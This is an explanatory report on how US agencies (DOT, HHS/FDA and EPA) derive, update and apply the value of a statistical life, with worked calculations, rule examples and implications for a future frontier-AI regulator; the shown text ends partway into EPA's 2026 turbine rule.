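# Why government agencies value a statistical life differently, and what that means for AI regulation

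## What the value of a statistical life is and who sets it

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount of money that a government counts as a benefit when a rule or public investment prevents one expected death. Officials need this figure to compare a safety rule's costs, which are in dollars, with its main benefit, a lower chance of dying, which is not. In 2022 dollars, the US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $12.5 million (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021), while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a default of $10.7 million (*Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates*, 2024). A rule that prevents 100 deaths and costs $1.15 billion would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at DOT, which would value the benefit at $1.25 billion, but fail at EPA, which would value it at $1.07 billion. Estimates also vary greatly between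 countries, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator of household goods, noted in the Federal Register (2026).

Any agency that writes safety rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, will face the same choice. It would start without its own value of a statistical life (VSL), so it would have to borrow one or develop one. It is hard to judge how much that choice matters without knowing what a VSL measures, which the name doesn't make clear.

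### What the figure measures

The arithmetic starts from what people would pay to be slightly safer. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $50, on average, to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some hazard. The example comes from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, which the research arm of Congress published in 2010. Together the 100,000 people would pay $5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL for that group and that risk is $5 million. Dividing one person's payment by the cut in that person's risk gives the same answer:

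VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $50 ÷ (1/100,000) = $5 million

Willingness to pay here means the most money a person would give up for the stated benefit. A statistical life is one expected death avoided by slightly reducing the risk to many people, and nobody can identify whose death was avoided. To count statistical lives saved, an analyst multiplies the number of people by the reduction in each person's risk. A reduction of 1 in a million for a million people saves one statistical life, and a reduction of 1 in 100,000 for 500,000 people saves five.

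The VSL is not the price of a named person's life. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees regulatory analysis for the president, writes in Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies, that such values have "no application to an identifiable individual" and do not apply to very large reductions in one person's risk. Knowing that someone would pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk doesn't tell us what they would pay to remove a 1-in-2 risk, and few people could find the $2.5 million that simple scaling would imply. The risk reductions from EPA's rules typically range up to 1 in 1,000 per year, according to EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of public answers on the subject. EPA's economists disliked the term VSL and in 2010 proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, with the figure stated in dollars per one-in-a-million reduction in risk. On that scale, a VSL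 of $5 million becomes $5 per person. The proposal did not change the theory or the totals, and EPA's 2024 guidelines still use the old name.

Analysts could instead count the earnings lost when a worker dies, or the medical bills that a rule avoids. OMB prefers willingness to pay because, unlike these measures, it includes pain, suffering and quality of life.

A January 2010 rail rule shows how much an agency's estimate of benefits can depend on the VSL. After several serious accidents, Congress ordered certain railways to install "positive train control" systems, and the Federal Railroad Administration, a part of DOT, had to estimate the benefits. The agency expected deaths and injuries from this type of accident to fall by more than half. It valued each statistical life at $6 million, DOT's figure at the time, and each injury at a percentage of that. According to the Congressional Research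 Service, this put the value of avoided deaths at $175 million to $269 million over twenty years, and of avoided injuries at $133 million to $204 million. Together these made up more than 70 percent of the rule's estimated benefits, so a different VSL would have changed most of the total.

### Evidence from wages and from surveys

Mortality risk has no market price, so economists have to infer what people would pay to reduce it. Much of the evidence comes from hedonic wage studies, which compare the pay of workers in jobs with different death rates and control statistically for other influences on wages, such as education. Researchers interpret the remaining pay gap as compensation for danger. If workers who face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year earn an extra $1,000 for it, the implied VSL is $10 million. The method is attractive because it uses risks and wages that people have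 actually accepted.

The method's main weakness is how it measures risk. Researchers seldom know the risk a particular worker faces, so they usually assign an average for the industry or occupation. EPA concedes that most of the studies behind its default figure are hedonic wage estimates "that may be subject to considerable measurement error". Such errors matter because the analyst divides by the risk. If the true extra risk in the example were 1 in 20,000, the same $1,000 would imply a VSL of $20 million.

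Another difficulty is that a fatal fall at work differs from a cancer that appears decades after someone drinks polluted water. Workers have some choice about their jobs and some control over how they do them. EPA lists eight characteristics that shape how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable, delayed or catastrophic, and reports no consensus on whether several of them raise or lower the value, or by how much. Its outside scientific advisers concluded that the literature supported only two numerical adjustments, both for timing: raising the value as incomes grow and discounting deaths prevented far in the future. A wage-based VSL is therefore applied to other kinds of risk largely unadjusted.

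In a stated-preference study, researchers ask people what they would pay for a given cut in risk. They can ask about any hazard, including hazards that wages don't reflect, and they can question retired people and parents as well as workers. But respondents don't actually pay anything, and few have a feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100,000, so the answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it. When the CPSC withdrew a guidance document on children's risks in February 2026, it said in the Federal Register that the guidance rested on four stated-preference studies with unrepresentative samples, such as parents in Milan and in Orlando.

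OMB accepts evidence from both wage studies and surveys, and economists now screen the studies for validity before averaging their estimates. In *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life*, Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2024) searched the newer US literature of both kinds for papers that meet validity criteria. Reviewers must still judge which papers to keep, so two competent reviewers can arrive at different averages.

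### Updating the figure and putting it to use

A VSL goes out of date as prices rise and as people grow richer and can afford to pay more for safety. Agencies bring an old estimate forward with a formula. Robinson, Baxter and Raich (2021), in *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation*, dealt with both adjustments for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In general form the calculation is:

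new VSL = old VSL × (new prices ÷ old prices) × (new real income ÷ old real income)^e

The exponent *e* is the income elasticity of VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by one percent. If the old VSL is $10 million, prices rise by 30 percent and real income rises by 10 percent, the new VSL is $14.3 million with an elasticity of 1.0, $13.5 million with 0.4, and $13.1 million with 0.08. EPA has used all three elasticities as a range in its analyses. Two agencies that agree on every study could still have VSLs that differ more each year because they chose different elasticities.

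Every VSL needs a base year, the year whose prices and incomes it reflects. EPA's $10.7 million in 2022 dollars is the same estimate as the $4.8 million in 1990 dollars from its 2000 guidelines, adjusted for inflation. Without the base years, the two figures look like different estimates. DOT's figure rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 with no change in method.

If richer people will pay more for safety, each income group has its own VSL, yet US agencies apply one national average to everybody, which raises an awkward question of fairness. The economist Viscusi (2025) reports in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that, at an income elasticity of 1.0, the average VSL is 1.9 times the group-specific value for workers at the tenth percentile of income and 1.4 times for those at the twenty-fifth. He concludes that agencies already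 redistribute towards the poor and that explicit equity weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person, start from the wrong baseline. His argument is strongest when somebody else pays for the rule. If poorer people pay for it through higher prices, a high average VSL can commit them to more safety than they would choose to buy.

Analysts also derive a value of a statistical life year (VSLY), which is the VSL divided by the expected remaining years of life, usually after discounting those years. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, calculates it for a 40-year-old, who has 40.7 years left on average. Discounted at 3 percent a year, those years are equivalent to 23.1, and dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per year of life. At 7 percent, the result is $1.03 million. The method assumes that every year of life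 has the same value. EPA does not recommend it, partly because some empirical studies contradict its assumptions.

Break-even analysis is useful when nobody can say how many deaths a rule will prevent. The analyst divides the rule's cost by the VSL to find how many deaths it would have to prevent to justify that cost. A rule that costs $140 million a year must prevent 10 deaths a year at a VSL of $14 million, and 14 at a VSL of $10 million. The reader must still judge whether the rule will prevent that many.

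### Who decides in the United States

No single office sets the US figure. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required agencies since 1993 to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules. The requirements are most demanding for rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2010 that there were about 100 such rules a year. The agency presents its estimates in a regulatory impact analysis and sends them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that reviews major rules. The agency may go ahead with a rule only if it finds that the benefits "justify" the costs.

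Statutes override the executive order, and they differ on whether agencies can use cost-benefit analysis. According to EPA, most environmental laws do not require it. The Safe Drinking Water Act does, while the Clean Air Act forbids using it to set air quality standards. An agency may therefore calculate a VSL-based benefit for the record but be legally barred from basing its decision on it.

Circular A-4, OMB's handbook for these analyses, gives agencies considerable freedom in choosing a VSL. The 2003 version notes that most estimates in the literature fall between roughly $1 million and $10 million, but it recommends no particular value. The CPSC's Federal Register notice treats the upper end as $10 million in 2001 dollars, or about $16 million in 2023 dollars. An agency may use any method it thinks suits the rule if it explains and documents its choice and, as far as feasible, applies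 the method consistently. These weak constraints permit much of the disagreement between agencies.

Politics has imposed firmer limits. In 2003 EPA analysed the Bush administration's Clear Skies air pollution plan using a VSL of $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for older ones. In a sensitivity analysis, the lower value reduced the plan's estimated annual benefits by more than $13 billion. Critics called the lower value a "senior death discount". EPA's head abandoned it, the head of OIRA advised other agencies to stop using age adjustments, and Congress cut off money for any analysis that contained them. Circular A-4 also prohibits age adjustments, but OMB still invites agencies to consider showing results in life years beside the VSL. This partly undoes the ban, because counting remaining years tends to give older people a lower total.

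OMB rewrote the handbook once, in 2023, and withdrew the new version in 2025. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) traces the revision from a draft in April 2023 to a final text on 9 November 2023, which applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. OMB removed much of the discussion of the VSL from the final text, saying that the research was unsettled and that a summary of it would be of limited use to agencies. The revision also let agencies apply equity weights. Section 6(b) of President Trump's Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025 (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025) directed the head of OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the version of 17 September 2003, and OMB did so in February. In its standard values for 2026, HHS cites the 2003 text as the guidance in force.

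For each new rule, the same order requires an agency to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal and, so far as the law permits, to offset the new rule's costs by eliminating costs from existing rules. This requirement may matter more to a new regulator than any choice of VSL. The offset counts only costs, so a higher VSL does not make it easier to meet.

Independent commissions, which are not part of the president's departments, used to operate outside this system. In 2024 the CPSC considered itself not bound by OMB's guidelines. It now accepts that Executive Order 14215, issued in February 2025, requires it to follow them, and it has returned to using one VSL for all ages. If that reading of the order is correct, Congress could not exempt an AI regulator from OMB's guidance merely by making it an independent commission.

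Even with guidance and review, the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and some quantify no benefits (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). Robinson, who has helped several of these agencies value risk, attributes much of the problem to a lack of training, data and time. For rules with no quantified benefits, the choice between $10 million and $14 million does not affect the analysis, because the analyst has no estimate of deaths prevented to multiply by either value.

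### Current US figures

The table gives each value in its own base year, so the rows are not directly comparable. EPA's entry is the default in its guidelines. The agency has since stopped monetizing the health benefits of air pollution rules, a decision Krupnick criticises in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

| Body | VSL | Dollars of | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
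| DOT | $14.2 million | 2025 | Analyses with a 2025 base year |
| HHS (Kearsley) | $14.0 million (low $6.5 million, high $21.3 million) | 2025 | Deaths avoided in 2025 |
| HHS (Kearsley) | $14.1 million (low $6.6 million, high $21.5 million) | 2025 | Deaths avoided in 2026 |
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 | Default, which analysts update to the base year of the analysis |
| OMB, Circular A-4 | $1 million to $10 million | 2001 | Range of most published estimates; agencies choose their own value |

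## How the Transportation and Health departments reach nearly the same figure

DOT values a death prevented in 2025 at $14.2 million, and HHS values it at $14.0 million. HHS's value also matters for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the HHS agency that regulates food, medicines and tobacco. DOT's and FDA's values used to be much further apart. In early 2011 FDA's latest value was almost a third higher than DOT's, though not long before that it had been lower than DOT's. DOT and HHS reviewed the research separately, though they shared an adviser, and they now update their values with the same formula.

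### DOT's value from 1990 to 2012

DOT began with low values and was slow to revise them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department told its analysts in June 1990 to use $1.5 million and raised the figure to $2.5 million in January 1993. For the next fifteen years it adjusted only for inflation, reaching $3.0 million by 2002. In February 2008 DOT officials concluded that the figure was "seriously out of date" and nearly doubled it, to $5.8 million.

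In *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, Trottenberg and Rivkin (2011), two senior DOT officials, reprinted the 2008 memo with a small update. According to the memo, the old value had fallen behind partly because DOT had used a price index for the whole economy, when the Consumer Price Index better reflects what households give up to pay for safety, and because it had not accounted for rising incomes. The new value was an average of five studies, four of which pooled the results of many earlier ones. The five estimates ranged from $2.6 million to $8.5 million in 2007 dollars, and DOT asked officials in the memo to recognize "the essentially subjective quality of VSL".

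Routine updates took the value to $6.0 million in 2009 and $6.2 million in 2011. In 2013, DOT replaced the five studies with a different set and arrived at $9.1 million for 2012. For 2010, the old method gives $6.15 million in 2010 dollars and the new one gives $8.86 million, which is 44 percent more. Incomes had hardly moved, so nearly all of the increase came from DOT changing which research it trusted.

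### The nine wage studies behind the figure

DOT still uses the method set out in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013). The department had convened five economists: Cropper, Krupnick, Robinson, Viscusi, and Al McGartland of EPA. All five agreed that DOT should rely only on hedonic wage studies from the previous ten years that used sound statistics and took their death rates from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal count of deaths at work.

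The panel had good reasons to insist on this source. It covers every fatal injury at work, while a survey would cover only a sample, and records both the industry and the occupation of the person who died. Researchers can separate the risk to a roofer from the risk to a bookkeeper at the same construction firm. Some newer studies also follow the same workers from one job to another. If a worker's pay rises with a move to a more dangerous job, researchers don't have to worry that the two jobs attract people with different attitudes to danger.

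DOT found fifteen studies that used the census and kept nine. Three of the other six gave no estimate for workers as a whole. DOT dropped a fourth because it measured risk only by occupation, which the department considers less accurate than measuring it by industry. It rejected the last two because their results, $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars, were "implausibly high". The estimates from the remaining nine ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and averaged $9.14 million, which DOT rounded to $9.1 million.

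Rejecting studies because of their results is questionable, and here it changed the average a lot. If DOT had kept all twelve studies that gave an overall estimate, the average would have been $12.4 million. The median would have risen only from $9.1 million to $9.4 million, so $9.1 million fairly describes a typical study on the list, even for a reader who distrusts the exclusions.

The list also depends heavily on one economist, Viscusi, who sat on the panel and wrote or co-wrote six of the nine studies. The nine are therefore less independent of one another than nine studies by separate researchers would be. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since his six average $8.6 million and the other three average $10.2 million.

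DOT applies the average to everyone, regardless of age, income or mode of travel. It also asks analysts to repeat their calculations with a low value of $5.2 million and a high value of $12.9 million, both in 2012 dollars. In 2011 the department recommended treating the VSL as a probability distribution with a standard deviation of 45 percent. It dropped this approach in 2013 because it had no reliable way to estimate the distribution of an average taken across such different studies.

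The 2013 review also changed the income elasticity. DOT had used 0.55, so a 10 percent rise in real income raised the VSL by about 5.5 percent. Newer estimates were much higher. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak had estimated an overall elasticity of 1.44, with 2.24 for low earners and 1.23 for high earners, and Costa and Kahn had estimated 1.5 to 1.6. DOT chose 1.0 as a compromise, though no study on its list had produced that figure. The research was unsettled, and comparing richer and poorer workers at one moment may not show how a whole population's willingness to pay changes as it grows richer.

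### One yearly update, step by step

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) contains all the inputs for moving the value from 2012 to 2015:

1. Start with the 2012 value of $9.1 million.
2. Adjust for prices. The Consumer Price Index rose by 3.23 percent over the three years, and $9.1 million × 1.0323 = $9.39 million.
3. Adjust for income. Median weekly earnings rose by 1.79 percent after inflation. With an elasticity of 1.0 the multiplier is 1.0179, and $9.39 million × 1.0179 = $9.56 million.
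4. Round to $9.6 million.

With the old elasticity of 0.55, the result would have been $9.5 million. The elasticity makes little difference over these three years because real earnings barely grew, but its effect accumulates over time. DOT uses median earnings because very high incomes would pull up an average and make it less representative of a typical traveller.

Since 2021 the update has been a routine calculation. Putnam and Coes (2021) removed the values for later years from *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* and told analysts to apply the formula to new data as it appeared. The formula produced $11.6 million for 2020 and, by 2025, the current $14.2 million, which is 56 percent above the 2012 value.

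An automatic formula can pick up changes that have nothing to do with safety. The largest yearly rise in DOT's VSL series, from $10.9 million to $11.6 million, came in 2020. The earnings data cover only people with jobs, so the median rises when low-paid workers lose theirs. Layoffs during the pandemic probably explain much of that year's rise.

The underlying studies are also getting old. Their original results are in 1997 to 2003 dollars, and the most recent study came out in 2012. The panel wanted evidence from the previous ten years, and by that standard DOT could no longer use any of the nine.

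### How the value entered two vehicle rules

A rule on car roofs shows how a higher VSL can reverse a decision. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Under Obama, federal agencies raise value of a life*, a reprint of a February 2011 New York Times article, reports that the Bush administration considered making manufacturers double the strength of roofs. Officials estimated in 2005 that this might prevent 135 deaths a year in rollover accidents. At $3.5 million per death, the costs would exceed the benefits by almost $800 million, so they proposed a weaker standard that might save 44 lives a year. The Obama administration later adopted the stronger standard, with a new analysis in which each death counted for $6.1 million and the benefits exceeded the costs.

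The newspaper attributes most of the change to the higher value of life. The deaths alone can't account for it:

135 × ($6.1 million − $3.5 million) = $351 million

That covers less than half of the original shortfall. Much of the rest may have come from injuries, because DOT values each injury as a fixed fraction of the VSL. The current fractions include 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. When the VSL rises by 74 percent, as it did here, the value of preventing each injury rises by the same percentage. Other inputs may also have changed between the two analyses.

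The value per death in a DOT rule can differ slightly from the department's official VSL because analysts may add costs such as medical care. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars* gives a "comprehensive cost" of $6.3 million for each road death, when the official VSL was $6.0 million.

The choice of VSL mattered much less in the 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), DOT's road safety agency, required all new cars and light trucks to have systems that brake when a crash is imminent. NHTSA estimated in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports NHTSA's cost estimate as $354 million a year, or about $23 per vehicle.

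With DOT's value for 2023, the lives saved are worth roughly 362 × $13.2 million = $4.8 billion a year, more than thirteen times the rule's cost. Discounting would reduce this, since a new car prevents crashes over many years, but hardly by a factor of thirteen. Preventing the injuries would add 24,321 × 0.003 × $13.2 million, or nearly $1 billion, even if all of them were minor. Ignoring injuries, the rule costs about $980,000 per life saved, so its benefits would have exceeded its costs even with the $1.5 million per life that DOT used in 1990.

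Congress had ordered DOT to require these systems, so the analysis could influence the details of the rule but not whether to have one. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, and in November 2024 NHTSA granted parts of several petitions to reconsider the rule.

### The range behind HHS's value

HHS settled on a value much later than DOT. In 2010 an HHS official told the Congressional Research Service that he knew of no department-wide policy, and compared HHS to a "holding company" whose agencies each set their own. In 2016 the department issued common guidelines for regulatory analysis. For the VSL, it relied on a review it had commissioned from Robinson and the economist James Hammitt, who searched the literature for studies that met set criteria. Their estimates for the average American ranged from $4.2 million to $13.7 million, in 2013 dollars and at 2013 incomes.

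HHS took the bottom of this range as its low value, the top as its high value and the midpoint, $9.0 million, as its central value. A midpoint is simple to explain, but it doesn't reflect where most of the estimates lie. If the top of the range had been $2 million lower, the central value would have been $1 million lower, even with every other estimate unchanged. DOT's average of nine studies is less sensitive to any one result. Removing its highest study would lower the average by less than $0.5 million.

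The guidance that Robinson and colleagues wrote for HHS includes a worked update from 2013 to 2020. The price index rose from 232.957 to 258.811, and real weekly earnings rose from about $333 to $380. With an elasticity of 1.0, the calculation is:

$9.0 million × (258.811 ÷ 232.957) × (380 ÷ 333) = $11.4 million

By 2025 the same procedure had raised all three values by about 55 percent, to $6.5 million, $14.0 million and $21.3 million. For deaths prevented in 2026, Kearsley adds one more year of expected income growth, a little over 1 percent, but no inflation, which gives $6.6 million, $14.1 million and $21.5 million in 2025 dollars. HHS extends the series in the same way, reaching a central value of $15.6 million for deaths prevented in 2035. An agency whose rule will prevent most of its deaths ten years from now would therefore start from a higher value than today's.

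The two departments also have similar ranges. DOT's range of $5.2 million to $12.9 million becomes about $8.1 million to $20.1 million for 2025 when scaled up in proportion to its central value. HHS's range starts lower and ends slightly higher. Either range is far wider than the $0.2 million gap between the two central values, so reporting only the central values makes the VSL look much more certain than either department thinks it is.

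### When FDA would count years instead of lives

HHS calculates its value of a statistical life year (VSLY) by dividing its VSL by the discounted years of life that a 40-year-old has left. It uses age 40 because that is the average age in the studies behind the VSL. At a 3 percent discount rate, the total is 23.1 years, with later years counting for less because of discounting and the chance that the person won't live to see them. The resulting VSLY is about $611,000 with the central VSL, $285,000 with the low one, and $930,000 with the high one.

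FDA would normally multiply the number of deaths a rule prevents by the VSL. It would use the value per year if its evidence on a hazard measured lost life expectancy instead of deaths. When a rule mostly affects very old or very young people, HHS also asks for a calculation in life years to test the main result. This test uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year of poor health as less than a full year. A QALY is worth more than an ordinary life year, at $726,000 in 2026, because HHS divides the same VSL by fewer years.

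Robinson and colleagues show how much the test can change a result, using a hypothetical rule that prevents 100 deaths a year from 2023 to 2027. With the standard VSL, about $11.7 million in 2023, the benefits have a present value of $5.6 billion. If everyone saved is 75, each has only 7.94 discounted QALYs left, worth about $590,000 apiece. The value per death prevented falls to $4.7 million and the total to $2.25 billion. The benefits of a costly rule to protect elderly people from contaminated food could therefore exceed its costs with the standard VSL but not under this test. HHS presents the test as a sensitivity analysis, so the main estimate still uses the same VSL for all ages, as Circular A-4 requires.

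Timing also affects FDA's rules, since many illnesses take years to develop. If people pay for protection now but their risk falls only later, HHS discounts the VSL over the delay. A three-year delay at 3 percent reduces $11.7 million to $10.7 million. A twenty-year delay would reduce today's $14.1 million to $7.8 million at 3 percent and $3.6 million at 7 percent. For a rule aimed at slow diseases such as cancer, the delay and the discount rate matter far more than the choice between DOT's and HHS's starting values.

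### The gap around 2010 and how it closed

In 2010 FDA had no written policy on the VSL. One of its officials told the Congressional Research Service that the agency tended to follow EPA, but a study of FDA rules from 2003 to 2005 had found that the agency often used $5 million. DOT's 2008 memo quotes OMB as saying that FDA used $5 million or $6.5 million, "usually both". FDA's figures were then typically below or close to DOT's $5.8 million.

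FDA's values then changed from one rule to the next. In a 2009 rule on warning labels for acetaminophen, a common painkiller, it valued a life at $5 million. A few months later, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, FDA admitted that it had counted the cost of only one new label when the rule required two. It said the benefits still exceeded the costs because the value of a life was $7 million.

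The higher VSL could have made the rule pass only in some cases. Suppose that the second label cost as much as the first, so that the correction doubled the costs, and that all the benefits came from preventing deaths. Raising the VSL from $5 million to $7 million increases those benefits by 40 percent. This would have changed the outcome only if the original benefits were between 1.43 and 2 times the original costs. Below that range, the rule would have failed even with the higher VSL, and above it, the rule would have passed anyway.

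Soon afterwards FDA went back to $5 million in a rule on salmonella. In 2010 it used $7.9 million when it proposed graphic warnings on cigarette packets. EPA's value, updated for inflation, was also about $7.9 million then, so FDA may have borrowed it. DOT was still using about $6 million, so within roughly two years FDA went from $1 million below DOT to $1.9 million above it. John Graham, who had overseen cost-benefit analysis in the Bush administration, asked the newspaper, "Why should the same clinical condition be valued differently at different federal agencies?"

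| Period or base year | DOT | FDA or HHS |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 rules | $6.0 million | FDA: mostly $5 million |
| 2010 to early 2011 | about $6 million | FDA: $7.9 million on cigarette warnings |
| 2013 | $9.2 million | HHS: $9.0 million |
| 2020 | $11.6 million | HHS: $11.4 million |
| 2025 | $14.2 million | HHS: $14.0 million |

By 2017 the difference had almost disappeared. Future of Capitalism's *Value of a Statistical Life* (2017), a blog post about a Bloomberg News article, gives $9.5 million for the FDA and $9.6 million for the DOT.

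Most of the convergence came from each department choosing a single value and keeping it. DOT's 2013 review removed the older studies that had kept its value low, and HHS's 2016 guidelines gave FDA a standard value in place of its rule-by-rule choices. The starting values for 2013 were close, at $9.2 million for DOT and $9.0 million for HHS. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent reviews would provide, because Robinson advised DOT on its review and co-wrote the one that HHS uses. Both departments also drew on research available in the early 2010s, so an error common to that research would affect both values.

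The two departments' figures have stayed close since 2013 because both use the same formula, with the same consumer price index, the same series of median weekly earnings and an elasticity of 1.0. The small difference in their starting values therefore carries forward. If HHS had chosen 0.55, the elasticity that DOT abandoned, its value for 2020 would have been $10.8 million, and the gap with DOT that year would have been $0.8 million instead of $0.2 million.

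## The Environmental Protection Agency's old estimate and its 2026 break with it

DOT and HHS have replaced the research behind their VSLs since 2012, but EPA has not. Its default of $10.7 million, in 2022 dollars, still rests on studies published between 1974 and 1991. In January 2026, the agency stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles and ozone, the two air pollutants behind most of the benefits it used to report.

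### Twenty-six estimates and a curve

EPA needed a value in the 1990s for a study of what the Clean Air Act had cost and achieved between 1970 and 1990. According to EPA's *Valuing mortality risk reductions for policy* (2016), a white paper for its outside advisers, the agency took 26 published estimates, fitted a probability curve to them and used the mean, which was $4.8 million in 1990 dollars. The 26 estimates come from at most 23 papers, since one paper supplied three of them and another supplied two. In 2022 dollars they look like this:

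| Evidence | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage studies | 21 | $1.34 million | $10.3 million | $11.7 million | $30.23 million |
| Surveys | 5 | $2.69 million | $6.3 million | $6.2 million | $8.51 million |
| All | 26 | $1.34 million | $8.6 million | $10.7 million | $30.23 million |

The highest estimate is more than 22 times the lowest. Even the same two researchers, Kniesner and Leeth, got $1.34 million for American workers, $7.39 million for Australians and $17.02 million for Japanese.

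The curve is a Weibull distribution, which allows only positive values and can have a long tail of high ones. Two numbers define it here: a scale of $11.91 million and a shape of 1.51. The mean follows from a standard formula, in which Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions:

mean = scale × Γ(1 + 1/shape) = $11.91 million × 0.902 = $10.7 million

A simple average of the 26 estimates gives the same central value as the curve fitted to them. EPA uses the curve to express uncertainty. Its standard deviation is $7.2 million, and it puts a 5 percent chance on values below about $1.7 million and another 5 percent on values above about $25 million. This spread probably overstates the uncertainty about the average, because it measures how much individual estimates differ. If the 26 estimates were independent, the standard error of their average would be only about $1.4 million.

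A bigger problem is the age of the evidence. All the wage studies came out before 1992, when the federal census of workplace deaths began, and DOT's panel insisted on using that census. EPA warns that the studies may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income". DOT also dropped two results as implausibly high, whereas EPA's list includes four above $20 million. Without those four, the simple average would be $8.2 million.

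EPA also tends to adjust the VSL less for income growth. DOT and HHS use an income elasticity of 1.0, but the white paper uses 0.40, the middle value in EPA's range, to update the VSL from 1990 to 2013. Inflation alone would have raised the VSL from $4.8 million to about $8.6 million, and income growth brings it to $9.7 million. An elasticity of 1.0 would have brought it to roughly $11.7 million. However, EPA measures income by GDP per person, which tends to grow faster than the median earnings DOT uses, and this partly offsets the lower elasticity.

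EPA's published default of $10.7 million includes no income growth. Adding only the growth from 1990 to 2013, at EPA's income elasticity of 0.40, would raise it to about $12.1 million. DOT's value for 2022 is $12.5 million, so most of the gap between the two published figures disappears once EPA's analysts adjust for income growth.

### Two values in one agency

From 2004 to 2008, EPA's Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the rules on air pollution, used a lower value of a statistical life than the rest of the agency. Its figure was $5.5 million in 2000 dollars, about 13 percent below EPA's official default of about $6.3 million. The $5.5 million was the midpoint of a range from $1 million to $10 million. The bottom of the range came from Mrozek and Taylor's review of 33 wage studies and the top from Viscusi and Aldy's review of 43.

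The water office never adopted the change. In *How to value life?* (2008), the Associated Press reported that the water office had used $8.7 million in 2006, while the air office used $6.9 million in a May 2008 rule on pollution from trains and boats (both in 2008 dollars). The gap arose partly because the air office had skipped a year's inflation adjustment. The water office had probably also adjusted its value for income growth, as EPA did in its 2005 analysis of a drinking-water rule.

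Preventing deaths accounts for more than 90 percent of the dollar benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, so a lower VSL reduces the total almost in proportion. The Associated Press calculated that a rule costing $18 billion and preventing 2,500 deaths would pass at the older value of $7.8 million but fail at $6.9 million.

The Bush administration had already abandoned its "senior death discount" when some environmentalists accused it of lowering the value to avoid tougher rules. EPA denied this and said it had relied on better studies. Viscusi, whose review supplied the top of the range, objected that the value should rise as people grow richer. Granger Morgan, who chaired EPA's Science Advisory Board, called the calculation "basically numerology".

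Morgan's criticism of the method seems fair. The two reviews' estimates differed partly because Taylor and her co-author put more weight on differences between jobs, and taking the midpoint does not show which approach is better. The result was less arbitrary than the method, though, since a third review, by Kochi and colleagues, found an average of $5.4 million. EPA never sent the lower value for peer review or changed its official guidance to include it.

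### Why the advisers' work did not replace the figure

EPA began looking for a new value in 2004. In 2009 its panel of outside experts, the Science Advisory Board, agreed that EPA should keep the old value until it finished reviewing the research. The agency proposed several methods in December 2010, and the board replied in 2011 with demanding criteria for choosing studies.

The board wanted US studies from peer-reviewed journals. Wage studies had to use the federal census of workplace deaths or equivalent data, and control for non-fatal injuries, industry and occupation. Surveys needed evidence of validity, such as respondents' willingness to pay more for a larger reduction in risk. Few if any of the 26 old estimates would meet these criteria.

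The board also asked EPA to examine whether people would pay more to avoid cancer than other causes of death. Only two of the surveys that met the selection criteria allowed a direct comparison, and neither found a difference. The board told EPA to include studies of risks reduced by public programmes, such as cleaner municipal water, alongside studies of private choices, but EPA found no such studies of US residents.

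In February 2016 EPA's economists sent the board the white paper, which proposed a way to combine the newer studies. The board made further recommendations in 2017. When EPA reissued its guidelines in 2024, it cited those recommendations, said it was still considering more recent studies, and kept the value from 2000. It reasoned that consistently applying a single peer-reviewed value best reflected the advice so far, and only the old default had been peer-reviewed.

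The agency thus required every replacement to meet standards that the existing value had never met. A new regulator could get stuck with its first VSL in the same way if it required peer review for any change but set no deadline for finishing the review.

### The 2026 turbine rule

EPA announced its break with past practice in a rule about gas turbines, which drive many electricity generators and pipeline compressors. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), published on 15 January, limits the nitrogen oxides that new turbines may emit. In the air, these gases help form ozone and PM2.5 (particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across). Studies link both pollutants to serious lung disease, and PM2.5 to early death.

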